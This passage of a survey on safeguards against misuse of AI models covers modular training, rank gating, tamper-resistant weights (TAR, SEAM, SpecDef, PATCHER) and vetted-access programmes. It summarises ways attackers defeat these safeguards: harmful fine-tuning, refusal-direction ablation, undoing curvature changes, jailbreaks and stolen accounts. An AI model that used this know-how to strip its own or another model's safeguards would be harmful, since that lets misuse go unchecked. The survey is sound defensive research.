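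Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one run yields 2⁴ = 16 configurations. The main results cover six of them: no modules, each module alone, and all four together. Virology performance held up when the other modules were also on, whereas LoRA adapters interfered with one another.

To test relearning, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 512 passages from each removed subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The attack was modest, using about half a million tokens per subject, or roughly 1.3 percent of the original training text on that subject. They expect that an attacker with much more data would recover some of the capability even from a filtered model.

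LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM in this experiment and are simpler to add to a model. GRAM's clearest advantage over both LoRA and filtering came when labels were missing. In a model with 400 million weights, the researchers hid half of the labels and let unlabelled text change every module as well as the core. GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while the other two methods each scored 0.85, but it lost a little general performance (0.96 against 0.99). This result matters because no developer can label an entire training set accurately. However, the researchers hid labels at random, and a real classifier would probably miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous detail in an otherwise innocent article. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind as an open question.

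#### Larger models

The third experiment repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more training text for the larger models. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size. As the models grew, their scores on removed subjects fell further below those of ordinary models of the same size and recovered less under fine-tuning. At 5 billion weights, the model scored higher than expected on virology with that module on, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they combined batches during training. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, so those results are less certain.

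Part of the improvement in resistance comes from the design of the test. The attack used the same amount of text at every model size, while the general training text grew about a hundredfold, so the attack on the largest model was much smaller relative to its training text. The scores are also relative to an ordinary model, which improves with size too. An attacker's options depend on the model's absolute ability in the removed subjects, which, as Roland and colleagues point out, was still higher in the larger models.

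All these scores measure how well a model predicts the next token of text, not whether it could answer a virologist's questions or help with an experiment. The models are also far smaller than frontier models, and nobody has yet turned one into a chat assistant, which might strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless cited modular training as a possibly promising way to make open-weight models safer. A developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted users.

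### Rank gating

GRAM has to be part of training from the beginning. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, add a switch to a finished model instead. Much of what a language model does is to multiply its activations by large tables of numbers. Rank gating rewrites each chosen table W as a sum of simple components in a fixed order:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b(g)a(g)

Each b is a column of numbers and each a is a row, so every product is a table of the same size as W. The layer uses only the first g components, where g is the privilege level. At full privilege it uses all of them and closely approximates the original, and it can do less as g is lowered. The developer can change g for each request without changing the stored weights.

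Dropping components from a trained model ruined its language ability, so Rauba and colleagues fine-tuned it to work with components missing. At each step, they trained the full model together with a smaller version of randomly chosen size. In their tests on simple algorithmic puzzles, lowering the privilege level gradually weakened the model and affected the hardest problems most.

That alone would weaken the model in every subject. To target one subject, the researchers measured the effect of reducing individual layers, then searched for combinations that damaged that subject and little else. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, they found settings that suppressed chemistry alone, or chemistry and biology together, and reported no loss in other subjects.

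A search through so many settings can also find one that happens to fail on the particular questions in the test. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, guarded against this by searching on half of the questions and testing the result once on the other half. Their version had 84 adjustable tables with ten levels each, or 10⁸⁴ possible settings. On the fresh questions, suppression of the WMDP subjects fell by half or more, and in cybersecurity the apparent suppression reversed. The model also turned out to be worse at neighbouring subjects that had looked unharmed. They used a different model and different tests, so this isn't a direct replication, but it makes the original result much less convincing. GRAM doesn't need such a search, because its training determines where the virology knowledge is stored.

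### Telling masking from removal

Masking knowledge and removing it can produce the same test score, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether it can still access the knowledge.

Rauba and colleagues did this with a simple puzzle, deciding whether the brackets in a string match up. They trained Pythia-1B on it at many privilege levels. At each level, they measured the model's accuracy with a normal prompt and with a prompt that told it to write a poem about the moon instead of answering. They also trained a probe to read the correct answer from the model's activations while it was following the poem instruction.

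At high privilege, the poem instruction pushed accuracy close to chance, but the probe could still recover the answer almost as accurately as the model gave it under the normal prompt, so the instruction had masked the ability. At the lowest privilege levels, the probe's accuracy also fell close to chance, apparently because dropping the components had removed the information from the computation.

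Vanagas and colleagues turn this comparison into a number, the masking gap:

μ = δ* − ε*

Here ε* is how far the model's answers score above chance, and δ* is how far the best available probe scores above chance. Suppose a model gets 25 percent on four-option questions, which is the score expected from guessing, and a probe on its activations gets 70 percent. The gap is 45 percentage points, and most of the knowledge is still in the model. A score well below chance is another warning sign, because a model can avoid the right answer that consistently only if it can identify it.

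A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information might be present in a form that this type of probe can't read. It may also be recoverable through training, so the relearning tests are an important second check. In those tests, Selective Gradient Masking and GRAM come much closer to removing the information than the unlearning methods do. Their models took about as long to retrain, or recovered about as little, as models that had never seen the text.

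Removal also applies only to the copy of the model the user can access. Under rank gating, the dropped components remain in the developer's file, and anyone who obtained it could restore the privilege level. Rauba and colleagues warn that suppressed abilities may return under fine-tuning or persistent prompting. Vanagas and colleagues therefore limit their claims to users who can send requests but cannot access the weights.

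### Whether dangerous knowledge comes apart from the rest

Every gate in this family assumes that a developer can remove the dangerous knowledge without removing much else. Roland and colleagues found some direct evidence for this when they switched off GRAM's virology module and tested the model on a sentence about a herpes virus. Prediction errors rose mainly on specialist words such as "latency" and "viral", while ordinary words and grammar were almost unaffected. They chose the sentence as an illustration, but the steady scores on general text also support the assumption.

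Other results suggest that the separation also weakens the capabilities meant to be kept. In the children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often text on the four special topics could change the core. Sharing the core made the model better at everything, including the topics they wanted to remove. When the text never changed the core, general stories scored 0.90, permitted topics 0.88 and removed topics 0.69. When it always did, general stories rose to 0.97 and permitted topics to 1.04, but removed topics also rose to 0.89, and to 0.97 after relearning. The tradeoff might be smaller or larger for virology, and a developer would have to measure it at full scale.

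Some dangerous abilities may not come from a labelled body of text. The cybersecurity module in GRAM learned from research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. But writing an exploit also takes general programming skill, which stays in the core because nearly every user wants it. Mythos-class models showed skill with virus shells that they had not been specifically trained for, and a developer would find it hard to route an ability like that into a module. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with useful ones, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

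Even a perfect module would switch off a whole subject, so it would not meet the original aim of blocking only harmful uses. Unlike filtering the training text, it would let the developer switch virology back on for the vaccine researcher, but the developer would first have to decide that she is trustworthy.

An attacker might also restore the missing knowledge by pasting virology papers into the prompt for a capable model to reason from. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as data filtering is. In an online discussion of GRAM, Roland and colleagues respond that the developer of a closed model could monitor the material and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. They add that supplying millions of tokens of virology is more work than asking a model already trained on it. Both points are reasonable, but monitoring brings back the request gate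 that the switch was meant to improve on, and nobody can monitor a model that an attacker has downloaded.

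## Making weights fail when someone retrains them for harm

Tamper resistance is the only gate designed for attackers who already have the weights. Ideally, it would make harmful fine-tuning fail without affecting benign fine-tuning.

The strongest argument for making weights resist harmful retraining is that they may become public even if the developer doesn't intend to release them. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) point to Meta's Llama, which leaked online even though Meta had restricted access. They argue that developers need a last layer of defence for such cases, even an imperfect one. For open weights, the main alternative is data filtering, which denies the filtered knowledge to everyone who downloads the model.

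Tamper resistance usually protects another safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning. If that safeguard is unlearning, a vaccine researcher who downloads the model loses access to its virology knowledge, just as attackers do. But she can still fine-tune the model for other work.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson and colleagues wanted to block one task while preserving another. They measured an attacker's head start as

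head start(n) = M(pretrained model, n examples) − M(untrained model, n examples)

where M is the best performance on the harmful task that the attacker can reach by fine-tuning on n examples. If the result is zero or less, the pretrained model is no more use to the attacker than one with random weights.

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, has two loops. The inner loop simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for K steps. The outer loop changes the starting weights so that this fine-tuning goes badly:

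minimise L(desired)(θ) − (1/K) × [L(harmful)(θ₁) + … + L(harmful)(θ_K)]

Here θ is the starting weights, and θ₁ to θ_K are the weights after each simulated step. L is the loss, a measure of the model's error on a task. The minus sign means the outer loop raises the attacker's error while lowering the error on the desired task.

The method was tested on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. The desired task was to identify the person's profession, and the harmful task was to identify their gender. The pronouns were replaced with "they" and "their" because gendered pronouns would have let even an untrained model learn the harmful task from ten examples.

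After fine-tuning, the blocked model identified gender about as well as an untrained model, and it could still identify professions. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough, even though the test attacker could take up to 1,000 steps and try 50 combinations of settings, including different learning rates (how far the weights move at each step). An older method that removed gender information without simulating fine-tuning had no apparent effect.

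The developer must know the harmful task in advance and have data for it. The experiment also gives little evidence about whether the model can still be trained for benign tasks, because Henderson and colleagues tested only one, and the blocking process had already trained the model on it.

### TAR: simulating the attacker on a chat model

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended this idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights. Their method is called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts with a form of unlearning that scrambles the model's activations on text about a dangerous subject. A second stage then makes the unlearning harder to undo, using this two-level objective:

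minimise over θ: λ(TR) × E[L(TR)(attack(θ); D(TR))] + λ(retain) × L(retain)(θ; D(retain))

- θ is the weights that the developer will release.
- attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them, and E is the average over a set of simulated attackers.
- D(TR) is text on the dangerous subject, kept separate from the text the simulated attackers train on.
- L(TR) is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attack has failed.
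- D(retain) is harmless text. L(retain) adds the model's error in predicting that text to the squared distance between its current activations and those it had before this stage.
- λ(TR) and λ(retain) set the balance between the two goals. Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1, or 3 and 1 for chemistry.

In the inner loop, TAR fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker would. In the outer loop, it measures L(TR) at points along that path and calculates which changes to the attacked weights would reduce it. It then applies those changes to the pre-attack weights, along with changes that reduce L(retain). This is an approximation, because an exact calculation would have to trace the effect of the starting weights through every simulated step. TAR repeats the process 750 times on eight A100 processors.

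The choice of L(TR) mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's error, as Henderson and colleagues had done, the error rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell quickly. Maximising entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its predictions over possible next words, worked better. It eventually hindered the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

They then attacked the model with 26 fine-tuning set-ups in biology and 24 each in chemistry and cybersecurity. The table gives the percentage of WMDP questions answered correctly, with averages over all the attacks. Guessing would score 25%. The last column covers unrelated subjects from MMLU.

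| Subject | Original model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Li and colleagues' unlearning after attack | Unrelated subjects, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

TAR resisted retraining much better than ordinary unlearning did, but it lowered scores on unrelated subjects by 10.6 points on average, about a quarter of the original model's margin over guessing. Reducing λ(TR) from 4 to 1 in biology recovered most of that loss, raising the score on unrelated subjects to 62.5, but it also raised the score after attack to 39.9.

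The test attackers took 500 steps, compared with 64 in training. Most used one of the two learning rates that TAR had simulated, 0.00002 and 0.00004. TAR protected less consistently against some other learning rates and against attacks that used LoRA adapters. Outside researchers found, and Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed, that at 1,000 steps the protection also varied with the order of the attacker's examples.

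TAR can learn to resist a particular attack. One kind of attack raised the biology score of an earlier version to 58.7 percent. After the researchers added a short version of that attack to the simulated set, the score reached only 29.7 percent. This is encouraging for a developer who knows which attacks to expect, but it also suggests that the protection depends on anticipating them.

To test whether the biology-protected model could still be trained for harmless uses, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned it on economics. Its economics score rose from 59.7 to 64.7 percent, while its score on the dangerous biology questions rose by only 2 points. Economics is an easy case, though. The text that stood in for dangerous biology included a lot of ordinary cell biology, so a laboratory's fine-tuning on its own papers might closely resemble an attack. When TAR stopped an attack, the model's general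 ability usually suffered too. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that benign users could end up with a poor model if their data contains text from the restricted subject.

TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After harmful fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 percent of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5 percent against the original. Before any fine-tuning, TAR had made the model easier to jailbreak, raising the success rate from 14.7 to 31.4 percent. It also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3.

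### SEAM: making harmful training destructive

TAR tends to damage a model under attack as a side effect, whereas Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026) cause such damage deliberately in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. They argue that earlier defences make an attack harder but leave the gradient on harmful examples pointing towards a harmful model, so a more intensive attack still succeeds. With their method, SEAM, they try to arrange the weights so that each training step towards harm also reduces the model's general competence.

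SEAM uses two gradients. The harmful gradient g(a) comes from harmful questions with compliant answers, and the benign gradient g(b) comes from ordinary instructions and answers. The self-destructive loss is the cosine of the angle between them:

L(sd) = g(a)·g(b) / (|g(a)| |g(b)|)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so when the gradients are opposed, reducing the error on harmful answers increases the error on benign ones.

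Suppose a model has only two weights and a benign gradient of (3, 4), and an attacker takes one step with a learning rate of 0.01. A step this small changes either loss by roughly −0.01 times the dot product of g(a), the gradient the attacker follows, and that loss's gradient.

| | Harmful gradient g(a) | Cosine | Change in harmful loss | Change in benign loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | (4, −3) | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
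| After SEAM | (−4, −3) | −0.96 | −0.25 | +0.24 |

In the ordinary model, the attacker's step has no effect on benign performance. After SEAM, the attacker makes the same progress on the harmful task, but benign performance worsens by almost as much. A benign step of the same size would lower the benign loss by 0.25 and raise the harmful loss by 0.24, so benign fine-tuning would push the model away from harm. In a real model, the gradients have billions of entries and change after every step, so Wang and colleagues had to test whether the effect lasts.

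The full loss has two more terms:

L(θ) = L(ul) + α L(up) + β L(sd)

L(ul) is an unlearning term that raises the model's error on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more retraining steps and damages the model more in the process. L(up) trains the model to refuse the same harmful questions, which also keeps the unlearning from ruining the model. The constants α and β are 1 and 0.01.

Minimising L(sd) exactly would require knowing how each gradient responds to a change in every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, a table of these responses would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. SEAM instead nudges the weights, recalculates the gradients and estimates the response from the difference. Even so, training takes about three times as long as it would without L(sd).

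#### Results under attack

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with SEAM for 500 steps, using 4,000 harmful and 4,000 benign examples. They then attacked it with 1,000 new harmful examples for 250 steps, at five learning rates. In the table, harmfulness is a classifier's average score for the model's answers, and general ability is the average score on four standard tests. Both scores range from 0 to 100 and are averaged over 20 runs.

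| Attacker's learning rate | Ordinary model: harmfulness | Ordinary model: general ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The ordinary model became harmful and remained competent. The SEAM model kept refusing under the weaker attacks, but under the two strongest its output collapsed into strings of words such as "the", "to" and "a". Fine-tuning a collapsed model on 10,000 benign, harmful or mixed examples for 50 passes barely improved it.

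SEAM also resisted attacks that used types of harm missing from its training. It came closest to failing in a long attack at a very low learning rate. After 12,500 steps, the model scored 9.9 for harmfulness and 39.2 for general ability. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised when its harmfulness score passes 10 while its general score is still above 30, so this model was just below the harmfulness threshold. At 50,000 steps, the model collapsed.

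An attacker who edits the weights without training avoids the trap. Wang and colleagues tried a method from Arditi and colleagues that suppresses the refusal direction in the activations. It succeeded 98 percent of the time against SEAM and 99 percent against the ordinary model. Adding more varied refusals to the training reduced its success rate to 36 percent. The attack's success shows that SEAM leaves much of the model's harmful capability in place.

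#### Effects on benign use

SEAM reduced Llama-2-7B's general ability score only slightly, from 51.6 to 50.8, before any attack. After fine-tuning on four ordinary tasks, including mathematics and classifying news articles, the SEAM model scored between 1.5 points worse and 3.3 points better than the original. Other models lost more general ability before any attack, including a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights that fell from 61.5 to 55.2.

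Wang and colleagues also tested harder benign cases. Fine-tuning the SEAM model on prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless didn't reduce its general ability. When a fifth of an otherwise benign dataset was harmful, the model stayed competent and its harmfulness score reached only 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the ordinary model. So a benign user with a few bad examples would probably not destroy the model by accident. All of these tests concern refusals, so they don't show whether SEAM could distinguish a vaccine laboratory's virology data from an attacker's.

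*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes two similar traps built by other researchers. CTRAP encourages a model to repeat a fixed token after a simulated harmful update. SDD pairs harmful instructions with unrelated, high-quality benign answers so that malicious fine-tuning damages the model's general ability.

### Spectral deformation: slowing the training

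TAR and SEAM both need examples of harmful training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs none, called spectral deformation (SpecDef). It leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes its weights much harder to train.

It works by increasing the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the slope changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a large step overshoots, so the attacker has to use a low learning rate and take more steps. Even for the best possible method that uses only gradients, the number of steps needed is about

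k = √(2Ld²/ε) − 1

where L is the maximum curvature, d is the distance from the current weights to the ones the attacker wants, and ε is the error the attacker will accept. If L rises 10,000-fold, the attacker needs about 100 times as many steps.

SpecDef increases the curvature by changing the singular values of some weight matrices, which measure how much a matrix stretches its input in different directions. Any matrix W can be written as

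W = UΣVᵀ

where U and V contain the directions and Σ the singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest values by a chosen factor to get a new set, Σ′, and then adds a layer that cancels the change:

(UΣΣ′⁻¹Uᵀ)(UΣ′Vᵀ) = UΣVᵀ

For example, SpecDef could replace a layer that multiplies its input by 2 with one that multiplies by 2,000, followed by one that multiplies by 0.001. The output would stay the same. But adding 0.001 to the second new weight would double the output, while adding it to the original weight would have changed the output by only 0.05 percent. A learning rate that was safe before would now destabilize training.

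The developer runs SpecDef once, before release, which takes less than 15 seconds on ten layers of GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model. Rosati and colleagues report that SpecDef slows both ordinary training methods and some that adjust for curvature.

However, SpecDef isn't selective, because it slows benign fine-tuning just as much as harmful fine-tuning. The model still performs well on benign tasks, but it becomes harder to fine-tune for them. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning* mentions a related method that tries to hinder only one designated task, by shaping the curvature an attacker would encounter when training a simple classifier on top of the model.

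SpecDef makes no assumption about the attacker's data, but it does assume that the attacker won't recognise the change and undo it. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training, though doing so enlarges the model in proportion to the number of altered layers. They also prove that this limit applies to a broad class of methods that work by slowing training. They therefore think that slower training may help against accidental misuse, but that developers will need something else against determined attackers.

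### Simulating longer attacks

Another way to improve on TAR is to train against stronger simulated attackers. Tamirisa and colleagues found that longer simulated attacks gave longer-lasting protection, but TAR has to run a new attack for every update to the defended model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) introduces PATCHER, which reuses each attack many times.

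PATCHER first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps. It subtracts the original weights from the attacked ones to get an attack vector δ, the total change that the attack made. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both with and without that change:

L(def)(θ) = α L(θ + δ; D(safe)) + (1 − α) L(θ; D(safe))

θ is the defended weights, D(safe) is a set of harmful questions with safe answers, L is the error in reproducing those answers, and α is 0.5. PATCHER repeats the cycle 15 times with a new attack vector each time. On a small model this took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training and 2.5 hours for TAR. Running the attack and defence at the same time on separate processors cut it to 1.55 hours.

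The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model. The attacker fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to 18.2 percent of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 56.0 percent for a model given ordinary safety training. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps greatly improved the defence, but the gains then levelled off, possibly because a long simulated attack drifts away from the path a real one would take.

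The size of the improvement depends heavily on which model judges the answers. With Qwen3-Max as the judge, PATCHER reduced the average rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks from 51.1 to 20.9 percent, a fall of 59 percent. With four other judges, the reduction was only 22 to 27 percent. PATCHER still performed better each time, but the smaller reduction is probably safer to rely on.

The defence was also weaker when the attack differed from the simulated one. When the attacker's learning rate was five times the 0.00001 that PATCHER simulates, the average rate of harmful answers rose to 64.4 percent, compared with 79.9 percent for ordinary safety training. Some choices of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also weakened the defence. When the harmful examples came from a different dataset, the rate on AdvBench was 71.4 percent, only slightly below the 76.1 percent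 for ordinary training. On Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, PATCHER reduced this rate from 90.7 to 56.4 percent, which still leaves an attacker with a usable model.

PATCHER seems to impair benign use only slightly. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the defended model scored 41.9 percent on MMLU, compared with 35.7 percent for the model with ordinary safety training. The defended model could still learn mathematics, though less through LoRA than through full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that a model trained to withstand small changes to its weights may respond less to LoRA's limited updates, including benign ones. But the model with ordinary safety training did no better through LoRA at the same learning rate, so PATCHER may not be the cause.

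## Deciding by who is asking: vetted and tiered access

The strongest argument for trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the public doesn't get, is that the text of a request often doesn't show whether the use is harmful. A hospital's security engineer might ask for a working exploit for a newly published software flaw to check that a patch works, while a ransomware gang might want the same exploit to break into hospitals that haven't patched. If both send the same request, no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone. Knowing that the request comes from the hospital's security team makes the harmless explanation much more likely. It also makes the user accountable, because the developer knows whom to cut off or report if something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) makes this case, arguing that risk depends on the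 user and the level of access as well as on the model.

Anthropic had a similar experience with biology. After Fable 5's launch, the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new version flags harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine 85 percent less often. But The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so professional researchers could not yet rely on it. A better classifier could distinguish elementary questions from research, but it couldn't establish who was doing the research, so Anthropic turned to vetting.

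### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the general approach, in which the developer offers controlled interaction with a model instead of publishing it. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from escaping those limits by altering the model or building their own copy.

Use controls can be procedures as well as software. Shevlane suggests, for example, that a developer who doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could vet users and turn away anyone who plans to use it for diagnosis. Unlike removing medical text from the training data, this leaves the medical knowledge available for other purposes.

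Shevlane argues for serving a model through an interface because a model is both information and a tool. Withholding part of the information rarely separates good uses from bad ones, because users end up with either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies, but users could find substitutes online. An interface lets people use the tool without having the information. The developer can then screen requests, close accounts and withdraw a capability that later proves dangerous.

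### Anthropic's programmes

Project Glasswing began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of security teams and infrastructure providers instead of releasing it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 organisations by June. The 150 newest members came from 15 countries and industries such as power, healthcare and communications. Members could then upgrade to Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted.

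In return, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It said it would use the data only for safety, log every time a person looked at it, and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Stored traffic helps Anthropic find attacks spread over many requests.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is open to applicants. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, Anthropic introduced it alongside a model that automatically blocked high-risk security requests, so that professionals could continue their work. Much of that work involves penetration testing, or attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The program originally had one level of access, but Anthropic divided it into three in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three levels in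 detail.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations whose testers do mainly offensive work | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids |
| Work allowed | Malware analysis, incident response, validating vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Penetration testing of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
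| Main checks | Identity or business verification, description of the work | Also evidence of a professional record, and a statement that staff have had background checks | In-depth review with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Approval relaxes the cyber classifiers but leaves the biology safeguards in place. Anthropic still prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. Members must accept data retention unless they already have an exemption. Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new review for current models.

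For biology, Anthropic runs the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Members get Mythos 5.1 with some safeguards adapted to professional research and all others left on. Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants when it launched the model in September 2026, and its announcement doesn't list the checks they went through.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and in April announced plans to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the expansion as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. Individuals verify their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the outside company Persona processes.

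OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. The public gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive, for penetration testing and similar work. OpenAI still blocks verified defenders from using the model to steal credentials, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems. It also says that, for the more permissive models, it may limit zero data retention, under which the provider stores none of a customer's traffic.

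OpenAI is more selective in biology, where its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits only select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls first. A related set of terms, *Trusted access for biology research*, makes the customer cover third-party claims if someone breaks the rules using the customer's approved credentials. That gives the institution a financial reason to supervise its staff.

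### One request at three levels

Suppose a security engineer wants an exploit for a published flaw so she can test a patch on her company's test server. If she asks anonymously through the public Fable 5.1, the classifiers send the request to an Opus model, which has its own cyber safeguards and may block it. With Defense Access, she should be able to get help from Mythos 5.1, because that tier covers validating vulnerabilities. However, her request is close to the boundary with the Red Team tier, where Anthropic puts exploit development. A Glasswing partner with Specialized Access could get the exploit and then use it in an authorised test of a power grid.

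OpenAI has published its models' answers to a similar request. The default GPT-5.5 refused to write the exploit and offered alternatives such as a scanner for vulnerable versions of the software. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to attack a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for the live attack, tried it on a local test service, broke in and retrieved basic information about the machine. OpenAI says it did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, so the answers differ mainly because of what each version refuses to do.

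The prompt that asked for a live attack gave only the target's domain name and no evidence that the user had permission to attack it. OpenAI was relying on whatever it already knew about the user. Vetting in general has this weakness, because a penetration tester with excellent credentials can still attack a system whose owner never agreed. OpenAI acknowledges that to expand access, it will need to be more confident about which systems people are targeting and whether they have authorisation.

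### Managed access to biological tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on biological as well as nuclear risks, has proposed a scheme for managing access to specialised biological models, many of which come from academic laboratories. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) bases the checks on a user on the tool's risk and how much of the tool the user receives.

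| Risk of the tool | Example | To download the full model | To use it through an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | General model of proteins or genomes, untested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
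| High | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

Above the lowest level, the required checks drop by one step if the host serves the model through an interface, because it can still monitor use and maintain safeguards. To establish that a user is legitimate, the host might check an email address and institutional affiliation. If users must have a reason for access, the host would also confirm their identity, perhaps by video call, and look for publications or other links to the scientific community. If they must have a specific project, it would check grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

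Companies that make DNA to order have similar procedures, and Carter and Butchello note that the companies' checks on high-risk orders often go further than any of these. Monitoring could begin with the number and pattern of a user's queries, though Carter and Butchello consider many of the more advanced methods underdeveloped. The framework is still a proposal. NTI plans to explore building a platform to demonstrate it, and wants funders and governments to create incentives for developers to adopt it.

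### Stolen accounts and insiders

An attacker who steals a verified user's login also gets that user's privileges, so vetting makes some accounts more valuable to steal. In response, OpenAI requires members with access to its most permissive models to use sign-in methods that resist phishing. Anthropic likewise requires these methods for its two higher tiers and will extend the requirement to Defense Access on December 15, 2026. On the same date, it will stop accepting API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach a model) from Defense Access members.

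These rules also make casual sharing harder. In Anthropic's Console, an organisation that exceeds its limit of approved users loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. But Anthropic relies on the applicant's own statement that several other controls, including background checks, are in place. Neither company can easily stop verified users from pooling what they obtain.

Insiders are a harder problem, because a corrupt employee at a real security firm would pass every identity check. Anthropic limits the damage by restricting the higher tiers to people on the team named in the application, and it retains data, which gives it a chance to notice misuse. An employee who has given their real name also has more to lose than an anonymous attacker. The programme documents contain no figures on misuse by approved users or on rejected applications, so it's difficult to judge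 how well these measures work.

### Who is left out

Vetting favours people whose legitimacy is easy to document. Carter and Butchello warn that the usual measures are biased towards established, well-funded institutions and against newer and poorer ones, particularly those in the Global South. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) had already asked how structured access could avoid entrenching inequalities between research institutions.

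Under Anthropic's rules, for example, an established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a single recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. This second route is a reasonable attempt to include small firms, but it excludes those registered less than a year ago, and independent researchers can't get beyond Defense Access.

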